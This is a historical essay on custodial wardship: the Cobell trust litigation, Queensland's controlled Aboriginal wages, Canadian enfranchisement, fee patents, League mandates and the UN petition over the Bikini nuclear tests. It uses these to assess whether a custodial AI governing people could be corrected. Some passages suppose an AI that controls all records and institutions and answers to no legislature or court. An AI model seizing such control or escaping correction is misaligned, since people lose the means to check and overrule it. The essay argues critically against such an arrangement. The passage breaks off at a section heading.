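Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, noticed unauthorised transactions in her tribe's trust, and an account drawing negative interest. She recalled in AlterNet's *David and Goliath in Indian Country* (2003) that when she asked the Bureau about them, officials told her she didn't know how to read the reports.

In 1994 Congress ordered the Interior Department to account for all the money it held in trust. Two years later Cobell and others sued to get that accounting, on behalf of a group of more than 300,000 present and former account holders. In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to obey the court's orders. That December, the U.S. District Court ruled in *Cobell v. Babbitt* (1999) that the government had breached its duty and could not say how much money the trust held or should have held. The D.C. Circuit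 upheld the finding of breach in *Cobell v. Norton* (2001).

The department then had to reconstruct more than a century of payments. In 2002 it estimated that checking every transaction would cost $2.4 billion, and a House committee asked for a cheaper plan. The next one would have cost $335 million, but Congress provided only $127 million over the following four years. Checking a single transaction cost $3,000 or more. By 2007 the department had cut its sample of land payments since 1985 from about 233,000 to 6,599. The appeals court had already thrown out an order for a fuller accounting, noting that the work might take two hundred years at the current rate of funding.

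The government's best evidence came from 37 accounts belonging to the plaintiffs or to people they had inherited from. Accountants found supporting documents for 86 per cent of some 12,600 transactions. When they compared leases with payments, they found a net unexplained difference of $32.04. This work cost about $20 million, for transactions worth little more than $1 million. The accounts were not a random sample, and the accountants usually did not check that owners received the money that left their accounts. The Bureau may still have paid many owners roughly what it owed them, but an owner had no way to find out whether she was one of them.

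The department planned to send statements of past transactions, but Judge James Robertson, who took over the case in 2006, thought they would be of little use. He pointed out that someone who opens a bank account with $500 knows the opening balance and can check what happened afterwards. The heir to a share of a plot may know neither the opening balance nor which land the money came from. The department did not intend to verify opening balances for most of these accounts or to list the land. It was also drafting a rule that would probably have treated a statement as accurate if the account holder did not challenge it in time.

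In January 2008 Robertson ruled that an adequate accounting was impossible because Congress would not pay what it would cost. He did not rely on missing records, because the evidence about them was inconclusive. That August he awarded the account holders $455.6 million, as Murphy (2008) reported in *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation*. A year later the appeals court cancelled the award and held that the department still owed an accounting. Cobell said that tens of thousands of beneficiaries had died since the case began without receiving one, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court orders Interior Department to account in Indian Trust case* (2009).

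The parties settled in December 2009. The government agreed to pay $1.4 billion to the account holders and spend $2 billion buying small shares of land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012). The settlement became final in November 2012, a year after Cobell's death. It replaced the historical accounting, which nobody finished.

### Aboriginal wages in Queensland

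Queensland's protection law of 1897 gave the state control over where Aboriginal people lived and worked and whom they married. Police officers served as their local "protectors". Many employers were cheating their workers, and from 1904 the state let protectors collect the wages, except for a little pocket money that employers were to pay the workers directly. During the First World War it made this compulsory for men. The protector banked the wages, and workers needed permission to withdraw them.

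*The biggest broker of them all*, by the historian Rosalind Kidd, describes what happened to these savings. According to her website, Kidd wrote her doctoral thesis from the department's files and has worked since 1995 with Indigenous groups seeking repayment. She is therefore an advocate as well as a historian, but much of her evidence comes from the government's own inspectors.

From 1919 the department took between 2.5 and 5 per cent of wages for an unemployment relief fund, and up to 10 per cent from workers with families on its settlements. It spent much of the relief fund on running the settlements and moving people there by force. It also took bank interest that belonged to the workers. In the Depression it added a quarterly levy of 5 per cent on savings above £20, and admitted that nobody had tried such a levy on white savers.

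An inquiry in 1922 found mistakes in nearly half of the protectors' levy calculations and recommended letting workers appeal. Another, in 1932, warned that the workers' accounts offered more opportunity for fraud than any others in government, and recommended letting workers see some record of their savings. The department rejected both recommendations but agreed to move the savings to Brisbane, which made them harder for the police to steal. The move also made the money easier for the department to use. In 1933 the department collected about £259,000 there, promptly invested £212,000 of it and kept the interest.

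A third inquiry, in 1941, was so critical that the Chief Protector had to resign. Workers still could not see their own passbooks until after a new law in 1965, and they could not ask to manage their own accounts until 1972.

Hans Pearson worked on cattle stations in northern Queensland from 1954 to 1962. He and his wife thought he had saved about £7,000, enough for a house, and had picked out two they liked. Then the protector told him that his account held very little. According to the state's version, recorded in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pearson v State of Queensland (No 2)* (2020), employers had paid in about £700 and Pearson had withdrawn £572, mostly through orders at the mission store. Pearson remembered withdrawing no more than £10 a year. His lawyers suggested that officials had charged him for rations that the state should have supplied free, or had committed fraud.

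The judge thought that Pearson was honest but that a court might well trust the ledgers over memories about sixty years old. Pearson had never received a statement. If he had seen one in 1957, he could have disputed a store order while the storekeeper still remembered it. By 2019 most of the officials were dead, and settlements had burned many of their old papers.

Pearson sued in 2016 on behalf of people whose wages the state had controlled between 1939 and 1972. Queensland agreed to pay A$190 million without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in January 2020. People registered claims for 11,948 workers, about 71 per cent of whom had died. Legal and funding costs took more than a quarter of the money. An earlier scheme had made much smaller payments to people who gave up the right to sue. Pearson had accepted $9,200 from it. He said the solicitor who advised him produced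 no record of what the state had received on his behalf.

### Why the errors lasted

Three explanations could account for errors that continued for generations:

- *The custodian lacked knowledge.* It could not correct mistakes that it could not see.
- *The wards lacked access.* They had the strongest reason to look for mistakes, but they could not see the books.
- *Those who knew lacked power.* Somebody had found the mistakes but could not make the custodian put them right.

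Ignorance explains many of the American errors. A bureau without a full list of its leases will not notice when a tenant fails to pay. But the bureau's leaders knew by 1988 at the latest that the books were unreliable, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the errors of the next two decades. Queensland's department knew all about its own levies and was ignorant mainly about what happened far from Brisbane. Inspectors seldom visited the cattle stations, and auditors in the 1960s said that the department had never had a way to make sure workers received their pocket money.

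Lack of access to records made problems harder to find in both places. Cobell, who had banking experience, saw only some of the figures, yet she found problems that led to one of the largest settlements the federal government has ever paid. Most owners got no regular statements until 2000. In Queensland, the department's own inspectors advised it to show workers their records, but it refused to show them any. The refusal protected the department, because the entries would have revealed the levies and the missing interest.

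But access would not have been enough, because some workers already knew they were losing money. Pearson said he had watched a police sergeant record larger withdrawals than illiterate workers had received. Neither he nor the workers dared to say anything, since people who complained risked exile to Palm Island, far from their families. In 1927, workers at Wrotham Park station refused to sign on again until they received almost £200 in unpaid wages. Kidd writes that the protector locked them in a shed used for storing poisons until they gave in.

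Auditors had little more success. They could embarrass the Bureau in front of Congress, but they could not run it. Queensland's auditors objected for years that the department was taking money without legal authority. In 1943 the state set up a welfare fund whose broad purpose made much of what they had criticised lawful. Private guardians also steal from their wards, but they cannot change the law to permit it. The wards of the Bureau and of the Queensland department also lacked the formal right to petition the United Nations, which people in its trust territories had.

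Some officials had the knowledge and power to put things right but chose not to. In 1969 Queensland's director of Aboriginal affairs opposed giving up control of more than 10,000 savings accounts. He argued that the state would lose investment income and have to pay for relief that the levies were funding. None of the three explanations covers this case, which was a failure of goodwill.

### A custodian with perfect records

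A handoverist can reply that an AI would keep perfect books. It would record every lease, owner and payment, and could check an entry for almost nothing instead of $3,000. That would have helped the American account holders greatly, because the Bureau could no longer have used its ignorance or the cost of an accounting as an excuse for not telling people where their money was.

This addresses the first explanation, that the custodian lacked knowledge, but largely fails to address the other two. Queensland's ledgers were good enough for the state to list, some sixty years later, nineteen welfare levies on Pearson's savings, totalling £31 3s. 8d. More accurate ledgers would not have stopped the department from taking the money or made it show Pearson the entries.

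Even if an AI showed everyone its books, people would need evidence it did not control to know whether they were true. The Navajo Nation checks federal figures for oil and gas income against records from other sources because it does not trust the government's data. If one AI ran the wells, the meters and the banks, there might be no other records. In 2004, at the Interior Department's request, the US Treasury settled a $4 million difference between their ledgers by changing its own figures to match the department's. An account holder could not tell from the matching ledgers whether either original figure had been right.

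Both cases only partly support the correction premise. Inspectors and auditors were fairly good at finding errors, but remedies took far longer. Queensland's workers waited more than thirty years to see the records that inspectors had wanted them to see in 1932. American account holders began to receive quarterly statements twelve years after the first independent audit, and only after Congress had required them and a court had found the government in breach of its duty. A custodial AI would not answer to a legislature or a court, so neither could force it to make such a change.

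Institutions that answer to voters can also keep bad books. The US Department of Defense failed its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024, so it would be unfair to blame wardship for every lost lease. But customers who distrust an ordinary bank can move their money elsewhere, which gives the bank a reason to keep accurate books even without an audit. Queensland's workers had no such choice until the early 1970s. Kidd found that once they did, people withdrew their savings and the balances held by the state fell dramatically.

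## How individuals could leave custody

Moving their savings freed Queensland's workers from only one part of custody. A ward needed a document to leave it altogether. Canada offered *enfranchisement*, which ended a person's legal status as an Indian. Most Australian states issued certificates of exemption from their protection laws, and the United States gave people full title to their plots of land. Officials decided who received these documents, so wards could not leave simply by choosing to. Many wards turned the documents down, and the United States ended trust protection for thousands of people without their consent.

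### Enfranchisement in Canada

Canada's law of 1857 allowed an Indian man over 21 to apply for enfranchisement, which gave him the same legal rights as other subjects but, despite its name, did not in itself give him the vote. Three examiners, including an Indian affairs official and a missionary, had to find that he was literate in English or French, of good moral character and free of debt. If he passed, he received a share of the money of his band (a community that the government recognises under its Indian laws) and up to 50 acres of its reserve, which he could use for life but not sell. He lost his Indian status, and so did his wife and children, whether or not they wanted to. His wife could regain hers only by marrying another man who had it.

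By 1876 only one man, Elias Hill, had given up his Indian status through this process, according to the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples' *The Indian Act*. Kirkby (2020), in *Paradises Lost?*, found 57 successful applicants up to 1900, including 36 from one tiny band, the Wyandots of Anderdon, most of whom chose to give up their status together.

Bands petitioned against the law and refused to let surveyors mark out the plots, so these numbers are poor evidence that wards were content with custody. Every man who left took part of the reserve with him, so his neighbours had a reason to stop him. Until 1884 a band council could block an application by refusing to grant the land. Parliament then removed that veto, which made it easier for a ward to leave but weakened the band's ability to protect its shared land.

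Canada also enfranchised people who had not applied. The Indian Act of 1876 enfranchised any man who became a doctor, lawyer, priest or university graduate. A 1920 law, which Parliament modified in 1922 and re-enacted in 1933, let officials enfranchise anyone they judged qualified. Women with Indian status lost it automatically if they married men without it and, as The Canadian Encyclopedia notes, received no share of the band's land or funds. Between 1955 and 1965 the government enfranchised 7,725 people, 5,449 of them involuntarily.

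In 1969 the Canadian government proposed to release everyone at once by repealing the Indian Act and ending Indian status. First Nations across the country objected. The Cree leader Harold Cardinal called the Act discriminatory from start to finish, but wrote that his people "would rather continue to live in bondage" under it than surrender their rights. The Act also shielded their reserves from sale, tax and seizure for debt, and repeal would have ended these protections along with the restrictions. The government withdrew the plan in 1970. In 1985 Parliament abolished enfranchisement and let people who had lost status that way reclaim it.

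### Passes and the ban on raising money for claims

In parts of western Canada, people who kept their status could not freely leave the reserve even for a day. During an armed uprising in 1885, a general asked the Indian commissioner, Edgar Dewdney, to keep people on their reserves. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pass System in Canada*, Dewdney replied that he had no authority to order this, but still told residents not to leave without permission. The uprising soon ended, but the rule remained. According to the historian Barron, the Indian agent or farm instructor signed each pass, which stated why the holder was away and for how long. Parents needed passes to visit their children at residential schools, and agents were encouraged to allow no more than four such visits a year.

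No statute authorised the pass system, and the police objected to enforcing it. Hayter Reed, the official most responsible for the system, knew it had no legal basis and wanted to keep First Nations people from finding out for as long as possible, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Introduction of Pass System*. Someone who knew the law could have ignored the rule or challenged it, so the system depended partly on the wards' ignorance of their rights.

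From 1927 to 1951, they also needed the government's written consent to raise money for a legal claim on behalf of their band. Anyone who collected it without consent risked a fine of up to $200 or two months in prison. Parliament imposed this requirement while the Allied Tribes of British Columbia were trying to take their land claims to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Indian department, presented the requirement as protection from lawyers and agitators who took people's money for hopeless cases.

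Some of them may well have done so, but the government could have dealt with that by limiting fees. Instead, according to *An Unwarranted Restraint* (Swiffen, Cherry and colleagues, 2026), the Department of Justice advised that the ban covered even gathering evidence. Applicants had to disclose their whole case. The head of Indian affairs could refuse consent "unreasonably", without giving reasons, and nobody could appeal. The Crown could therefore decide whether a band's case against it ever began.

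Swiffen and colleagues found only two prosecutions and one conviction. Officials used the ban mainly to watch and intimidate organisers, and in 1935 one official worried that a judge might find it an unwarranted restraint. Although officials were reluctant to test the ban in court, it could still discourage people from going to court themselves.

### Exemption in Australia

Other Australian states had protection laws much like Queensland's. Under Western Australia's 1905 law, a minister could exempt anyone who "in his opinion" ought not to be subject to it, and revoke the exemption certificate "at any time". The state issued 276 certificates between 1937 and 1944 and revoked 75, according to *Strategies of Elimination* (Ellinghaus, 2007). New South Wales approved applications more readily, granting 519 of the 648 it decided between 1944 and 1954, after collecting confidential reports on matters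 such as the applicant's skin colour, drinking, savings and housekeeping.

Certificate holders could drink in hotels and, in some cases, vote or draw a pension. Some parents applied hoping to keep the authorities from taking their children. Neva Grzybowicz, who grew up in Adelaide, recalled that police arrested her sister's white boyfriend whenever the couple walked down the street together, so her sister got an exemption.

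Exemption usually separated people from their relatives. According to Find & Connect, an Australian records service, exempt people in New South Wales could not enter a reserve even to visit family, and could lose their certificates for being drunk or for arguing with a representative of the Aborigines Welfare Board. Albert Namatjira, a celebrated painter whom the authorities had exempted, went to prison for supplying alcohol to members of his own community. In South Australia, Eddie Sansbury had to leave the mission where he had spent his life to draw his old-age pension, and then needed permission to visit. Officials there also used exemption as a threat. In 1935 the secretary of the state's protection board warned a couple that the board would probably exempt them for misconduct and forbid them any contact with Aboriginal people.

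Holders called the exemption certificates "dog tags", "dog licences" and "beer tickets". Yvonne Cook said hers still looked new because she never dared go anywhere that someone might ask to see it. Cyril Coaby refused to apply because the form said he would "cease to be an Aboriginal", which he considered an insult to his mother. A. O. Neville, Western Australia's chief official for Aboriginal affairs, noted with disbelief that some people scorned exemption because they thought they already had the right to live as whites did.

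Exemption freed people from many rules but left them dependent on the officials who could cancel their certificates. Anyone who wanted to keep a certificate had to go on pleasing those officials, much like Pettit's prisoner, whose jailer has left the door unlocked but can lock it again.

### Forced release in the United States

Land that the U.S. government held in trust for individual owners was free of property tax. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for any owner he found "competent". The owner received full title, called a *fee patent*, and could sell or mortgage the land but had to pay tax on it.

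Many owners had land but little cash. They borrowed against the land to pay the tax, fell behind on the loan, and then sold the land or lost it to the lender or the county. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, described this in 1928. She had not wanted "to be turned loose by the Government", and she sold her land because she could not pay her taxes and other debts.

In 1908 the Indian Office (now the Bureau of Indian Affairs) found that 60 per cent of the people with fee patents had already lost their land (McMillen 2025, *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*). It became stricter for a time, but from 1913 a new commissioner, Cato Sells, sought out more people to release. Competency commissions travelled from reservation to reservation. The one that visited the Cheyenne and Arapaho in early 1917 interviewed as many as 84 people in a day. Ellinghaus found that 87.4 per cent of those it interviewed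 said they did not want a patent, and that the commission declared about a tenth of these people competent anyway. That April, Sells announced that adults with less than half Indian ancestry would receive patents automatically.

Officials disagreed about what competence was. One agent thought that asking for a patent suggested incompetence, since the owner would gain little except a tax bill. Another, on the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, took refusing a patent as a sign of competence, so by these two agents' standards a person who wanted to stay in custody was more likely to be judged fit to leave it.

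Between 1906 and 1920 the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents, covering 4.2 million acres. It forced about 10,000 of them on landowners. From 1887 to 1934, Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. Ellinghaus cites an estimate by the historian Janet McDonnell that 23 million of the acres lost had passed through fee patents, including those owners had requested. Much of the rest was land the government opened to settlers after dividing up reservations, as it had done with the Kiowa reservation.

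Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused both their patents and the tax. They pointed out that the government had promised to hold their land in trust, tax-free, for 25 years. Their agent told them that every Indian in the country could meet in council for a year without changing the law. The Interior Department's lawyer decided that they were right, and the government sued the counties that had taxed them. After the government lost the first round, a Justice Department official advised against an appeal because the landowners' argument "would subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian". The government appealed anyway, and in 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that a patent forced on an unwilling owner did not transfer the title.

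The ruling helped few other people. Charles Burke, who had drafted the 1906 law and was now commissioner, decided that anyone who had accepted a patent or mortgaged the land had consented, even if they had mortgaged it to pay an illegal tax. Some owners had been away at war when their patents arrived. Congress later allowed owners to apply for cancellation, but only for land they still held. The government cancelled about 470 patents, less than 5 per cent of those it had forced on people. McMillen notes that the government has never offered anything to those who lost their land.

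### What forced release says in favour of custody

A defender of custody can fairly point to these losses. Trust protection kept land in Indian hands, and many people lost their land soon after it ended. The agent who had argued with Antelope came to believe that freeing everyone at once would be a betrayal as great as any in the early days. Many wards also asked to remain in custody. In 1921 a lawyer wrote to the commissioner on behalf of 229 Nez Perce who did not want officials to declare them competent.

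The forced patents show that a sudden release can ruin people. Some of the land sales are weaker evidence of this, because the owners had applied for patents in order to sell. People who wanted to keep the trust may not have wanted the Bureau to run their affairs. Nez Perce leaders described trust protection as property they had received in exchange for their land and independence. A landowner could want to keep a tax exemption and still object to an official choosing her tenants, but the government had tied such protections to official control, as Canada had.

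The wards also foresaw the result better than the commissioner did. In 1914 James Fast Horse, of the Pine Ridge reservation, predicted that land under fee patents "would melt like snow". A Cheyenne and Arapaho delegation told officials in Washington that swindlers would take everything. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913–1920* (1981) calls the commissions well-intentioned, although western congressmen also wanted the land on the market. If the intentions were good, the wards' accurate predictions are strong evidence against the knowledge premise. A defender can answer that a wiser custodian would have kept the trust in place, but the wards could not rely on a protection that their custodian could end against their will.

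### Who gained when a ward left

| | Canada: enfranchisement | Australia: exemption | United States: fee patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Officials; until 1884 a band could also block an application | A minister, protector or board | The Interior Department, through agents and commissions |
| What the ward gave up | Indian status and a place in the band | Some government aid, and often contact with relatives | Protection from tax, debt and sale |
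| Whether return was possible | For most, only after 1985 | Yes, but officials could also force it by revoking the certificate | Rarely, and only for land the owner still held |
| What the custodian gained | Fewer people to support, and smaller reserves | Fewer people to support | Fewer people to supervise, and more land on the market |

These custodians usually gained when a ward left, so departures gave them little reason to treat the remaining wards better. Wards put more pressure on them by refusing to leave. Canadian bands frustrated the enfranchisement law for decades, and the Coeur d'Alene landowners made the government change its position. Exit did have one indirect effect in Australia, where some exempt people campaigned to abolish the exemption system, according to the literary database AustLit.

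For people to be able to leave in practice, someone other than the custodian would have had to decide disputed cases, as a judge does when an adult under guardianship asks for their rights back. People would also have had to know their rights and be free to travel and hire a lawyer. They would have needed to be able to leave without losing their relatives or a fair share of common property, and without leaving their neighbours too little to live on. A gradual release could have let landowners manage their own leases first, while keeping their tax exemption and a right to return to the trust if things went badly. To have a reason to improve, the custodian would have had to lose something, such as part of its budget, each time someone left.

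Many of these wards had somewhere else to go. A man who left a reserve could look for work in a town that the Indian department did not run. If a custodial AI ran the banks, hospitals and courts everywhere, it could release anyone who asked and they would still depend on it for money, medicine and justice. A real exit would require other people or institutions to keep providing those things, even while almost everyone preferred the AI's version.

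## Whether outside supervision worked and temporary rule ended

Canadian, Australian and American officials mostly judged complaints against themselves and decided when a ward could leave. Custody might be easier to accept if an outside body watched the custodian and the arrangement was meant to end. The League of Nations and then the United Nations tried this in more than a dozen territories between 1920 and 1994. Their record is evidence about both the goodwill and the correction premises, but it doesn't show who could supervise an AI.

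### The League of Nations mandates

After the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire, and several wanted to annex these territories. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, objected, and they compromised on a system of mandates. The system was based on a clause of the League's founding treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. The clause applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. Under it, their well-being and development were "a sacred trust of civilization", and "advanced nations" would exercise tutelage over them, much as Mill had argued for India.

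Seven powers ruled fourteen mandates, in three classes:

- *Class A* covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq, Syria and Palestine. The Covenant provisionally recognised them as independent nations that needed advice until they could stand alone.
- *Class B* covered most of Germany's African colonies, including Tanganyika, Togo and Cameroon. The ruling power governed them directly but had to suppress abuses such as the slave trade.
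- *Class C* covered South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands. The ruling power could govern them as part of its own territory.

The Covenant mentioned independence only for the Class A mandates. It also required the wishes of the peoples in those mandates to be a principal consideration in choosing who would rule them. An American commission found in 1919 that most Syrians did not want French rule, but France still received the mandate for Syria.

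Each ruling power sent the League an annual report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of about ten experts mostly from countries with colonies, never visited a mandate. It read the reports in Geneva, questioned an official from each government, and then advised the League's Council, where Britain and France had permanent seats.

Inhabitants had to send petitions through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. The Commission rejected petitions that conflicted with the terms of the mandate, so nobody could petition to end the mandate itself. In 1926 the Commission proposed hearing some petitioners in person and putting 230 questions to the ruling powers. Britain called such hearings "dangerous and useless", the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. The Council then decided to leave the hearing procedure unchanged, according to Hansard (1927), the record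 of the British Parliament.

### What publicity achieved

The historian Susan Pedersen studied the whole mandate system in *The Guardians* (2015). She concluded that the ruling powers did not generally govern mandates better than colonies (*Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood*, Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2015). In the 1930s, the American political scientist Ralph Bunche compared French rule in Togo, a mandate, with French rule in neighbouring Dahomey, a colony, and also found little difference for most inhabitants.

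Pedersen argues that the system made governments defend their rule abroad, by a standard they had publicly accepted and their critics could quote. Governments had expected this to show the world how well they governed, but publicity "cuts two ways", she said in Dissent's *Booked*. When people in South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa rose against their new rulers, the League had to investigate, and newspapers around the world reported their grievances.

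Publicity seldom helped the people who had complained. In 1922 South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who had resisted a dog tax, killing about a hundred people. According to the League of Nations, the Commission examined the affair from documents that South Africa supplied. It criticised the administration but could not make it compensate anyone.

Western Samoa had near-universal literacy, a working economy and a representative structure, and Pedersen thinks it could clearly have governed itself. In the late 1920s most Samoans supported the Mau, a movement against New Zealand's rule. One of its leaders travelled to Geneva with a petition in 1928, but the Commission refused to hear him. Only its Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, saw the Mau as a national movement like those in the Baltic states. The other members insisted that agitators had misled a simple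 people, a view Pedersen attributes to racism. In December 1929, New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession and killed as many as eleven people.

The supervisors therefore shared the rulers' mistake about what the wards could do, and because they had the same prejudices, they did little to correct it. Germany, which resented losing its colonies, was a more searching critic after it joined the League in 1926. The League's full Assembly debated the Commission's reports until 1934. After Germany left, only the Council reviewed them, and the press had less to write about.

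### What the United Nations changed

The UN Charter of 1945 replaced mandates with trusteeships and made "self-government or independence" the aim for all of them. Inhabitants could now petition the UN directly and speak before its Trusteeship Council, which sent missions to inspect the territories. The Council was split evenly between countries that ruled trust territories and countries that did not. Its members represented their governments, unlike the experts on the old Commission.

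Direct contact with wards made a difference in some places. A mission to Tanganyika in 1954 suggested that the territory could govern itself within about twenty years. Britain objected to any timetable, but the next year Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher who led the main nationalist party, argued for one before the Council in New York. In Togo, UN observers supervised the 1958 election, and Sylvanus Olympio's party beat the one France had favoured. Olympio had been bringing petitions to the UN since 1947.

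The Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan, including the Marshalls, became the only *strategic* trusteeship. This put them under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. According to the United Nations' *Article 83*, the American draft let the United States close areas to inspection for security reasons. It also required American consent to change or end the agreement. One member proposed letting the Security Council do so alone, but the others rejected this. The American representative had warned that his government could withdraw its offer if the Council adopted amendments it disliked. The United States later closed Bikini and Eniwetok, the atolls it used for nuclear tests, to UN missions, and the Security Council never reviewed the closures.

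### Bikini and the petition of 1954

In February 1946, before the trusteeship began, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshalls, asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave temporarily so that the United States could test atomic bombs "for the good of mankind". Their leader, Juda, agreed, though Washington had already chosen the site.

The US Navy took the Bikini islanders to Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll with much less land. They soon ran short of food and asked to go home. By early 1948 they were close to starving, and officials moved them to a camp on Kwajalein and then to Kili, a single island with no lagoon to fish in.

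On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east. The military evacuated its own men first and reached the people of Rongelap two days after the explosion. Many had burns and nausea, and their hair fell out.

Seven weeks later, 111 Marshallese signed a petition to the UN, which is included in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). The signers called the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory" but asked it to stop the tests at once. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for everyone's well-being and could not take place elsewhere, they asked for evacuation beforehand, safety instruction, training for local medical workers and money for lost property.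 They pointed out that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if anyone had told them not to drink the water.

They also feared losing more land. "Take away their land and their spirits go also," they wrote of their people. Japan, which had ruled the islands under a League of Nations mandate, had taken the best parts of six atolls for military bases, and the Marshallese had got only one island back.

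American officials suspected that sympathetic Americans had helped to write the petition. Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, said that he and others had worked on it for nearly a month, and that he had found the word "lethal" in a dictionary because the draft had too many "dangers". Heine, the petitioners' spokesman, was brought to New York by the United States, the government they were complaining about, as an adviser on its own delegation. In his statement, which the United States Mission to the United Nations (1954) published, he remarked that New York banned firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and that a "super-fire-cracker" needed super-safety rules. The American representative, Mason Sears, called the petition reasonable and said that everyone exposed had recovered, but most of the Rongelap children who were under ten when exposed later developed growths on the thyroid.

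### The Council's answer and the tests that followed

In July 1954 the Council considered three proposals. The Soviet Union proposed that the tests stop, and no other member voted for this. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, and asking the United States to suspend them until the Court answered. Only Syria supported both parts of India's proposal. Britain, France and Belgium proposed that if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace, it should take precautions so that they did not endanger the inhabitants again, as Hansard (1954) summarised it. The Council adopted this third proposal by nine votes to three.

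The voting lists in Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* show how the Council's membership affected the result. All six members that ruled trust territories voted for the third text, including the United States, the subject of the complaint, while the other six members split evenly.

American officials worried more about the court, even though its opinion would not have been binding. The US Department of State's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, a paper for the next General Assembly, maintained that the tests were legal but advised keeping the question away from the judges. The department did not want to risk an adverse opinion or have the United States be seen disobeying one, and it wanted international discussion to end as soon as possible. This suggests that an independent judge could have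 put real pressure on the custodian even without the power to enforce an opinion. India did not raise the question at that session.

The Marshallese petitioned again in March 1956, when they learned that more tests were coming. They wrote that their first request had gone unheeded and their second had been met "to some degree". The people of Bikini and Eniwetok had still received no compensation. McCool (1956) circulated the American reply in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*. In it, the United States said that President Eisenhower himself had decided on the tests after studies found no other suitable site. This time the danger zone would contain no inhabited islands, and monitors with radios would be stationed on sixteen islands. The United States also said that it took its trust seriously, "conditioned only by its broader responsibility for world peace and security".

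The Council again recommended precautions and urged a quick settlement of the land claims. A news agency reported that the UN had given the tests its "blessing". That November the United States paid the Bikinians $25,000 and set up a $300,000 trust fund.

Supervision probably helped the islanders get safety measures and money. No later test exposed them to fallout on the scale of Bravo's, although the United States had its own reasons to avoid another such accident. But the petitioners had mainly asked for the tests to stop, and the Council let the custodian decide what was necessary. The Council also gave the tests an international approval they had lacked. The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshalls, 50 of them after the Council's first answer. The tests ended in 1958, when the nuclear powers agreed to a pause.

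The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination. Some Bikinians returned in the 1970s, but officials removed them in 1978 after finding dangerous amounts of radioactive caesium in their bodies. The Marshall Islands became self-governing in free association with the United States in 1986. The agreement provided $150 million for damage from the tests and closed American courts to further claims. A tribunal set up under it later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

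### Iraq and South West Africa

Iraq was the only mandate that the League released through its own procedure. Iraqis rebelled against British rule in 1920, and Britain put down the revolt at great expense. By 1930, Britain had a treaty that would let it keep air bases in an independent Iraq. Defending its rule to the League in Geneva had become a nuisance, and the Toynbee Prize Foundation's account suggests that Britain preferred a client state it could influence militarily and economically.

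The Commission had doubts, mainly about the safety of minorities. It examined a British report on Iraq's progress alongside petitions from Kurds (League of Nations, 1931). The British high commissioner assured the Commission that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of trust. Iraq signed guarantees for minorities and joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933, Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen killed Assyrian Christians at Simele and in nearby villages. Estimates of the death toll range from about 600 to several thousand. The League looked for somewhere to resettle the survivors but did not punish anyone for the killings.

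The massacre shows that ending custody over a people can leave a minority within it exposed, and a defender of custody can argue that Britain left too soon. However, Britain had recruited many Assyrians into the force that helped it control Iraq, which made other Iraqis hate them, and it chose its departure date to suit itself. The supervisors had correctly identified the danger but then accepted Britain's assurances.

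In 1946 South Africa asked the UN for permission to annex South West Africa. When the UN refused, South Africa declined to accept a trusteeship and soon stopped sending reports. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the mandate still bound South Africa. Ethiopia and Liberia then sued, but in 1966 the court decided, by its president's casting vote, that they had no standing.

The General Assembly revoked the mandate that October. South Africa stayed and kept its racial laws in force, even after the court ruled in 1971 that its presence was illegal. SWAPO, the main independence movement, had begun an armed struggle in 1966. South Africa agreed to leave only in 1988, after years of war in the territory and in Angola. It was under economic sanctions by then, and in exchange for its departure Cuban troops would withdraw from Angola. The territory became independent as Namibia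 in March 1990, more than 23 years after the General Assembly had revoked the mandate.

### Who decided that a people was ready

By 1960 many former colonies had joined the UN, and 43 African and Asian states sponsored its declaration that inadequate preparation was no excuse for delaying independence. The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records the debate. Britain said that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 people each, and that these people had to think carefully about their future. Australia argued that the people of New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of self-government without Australian help. The Assembly rejected a Soviet amendment demanding independence everywhere by the end of 1961, then adopted the declaration by 89 votes to none, with nine states abstaining, most of them colonial powers.

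Belgium ruled the Congo as a colony and failed to educate its people, leaving hardly any university graduates at independence in June 1960. The army mutinied within days. This seemed to support the case for more preparation before independence, but if unreadiness justified more custody, a ruler could stay longer by preparing its wards badly.

A fixed date removes that incentive. When the UN put Somalia under Italian trusteeship in 1950, it set a ten-year limit, so nobody had to persuade Italy that the Somalis were ready for independence. Italy left in 1960 as planned. The deadline could not guarantee good government afterwards, and a military coup overthrew Somalia's elected government in 1969.

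### Why the rulers left

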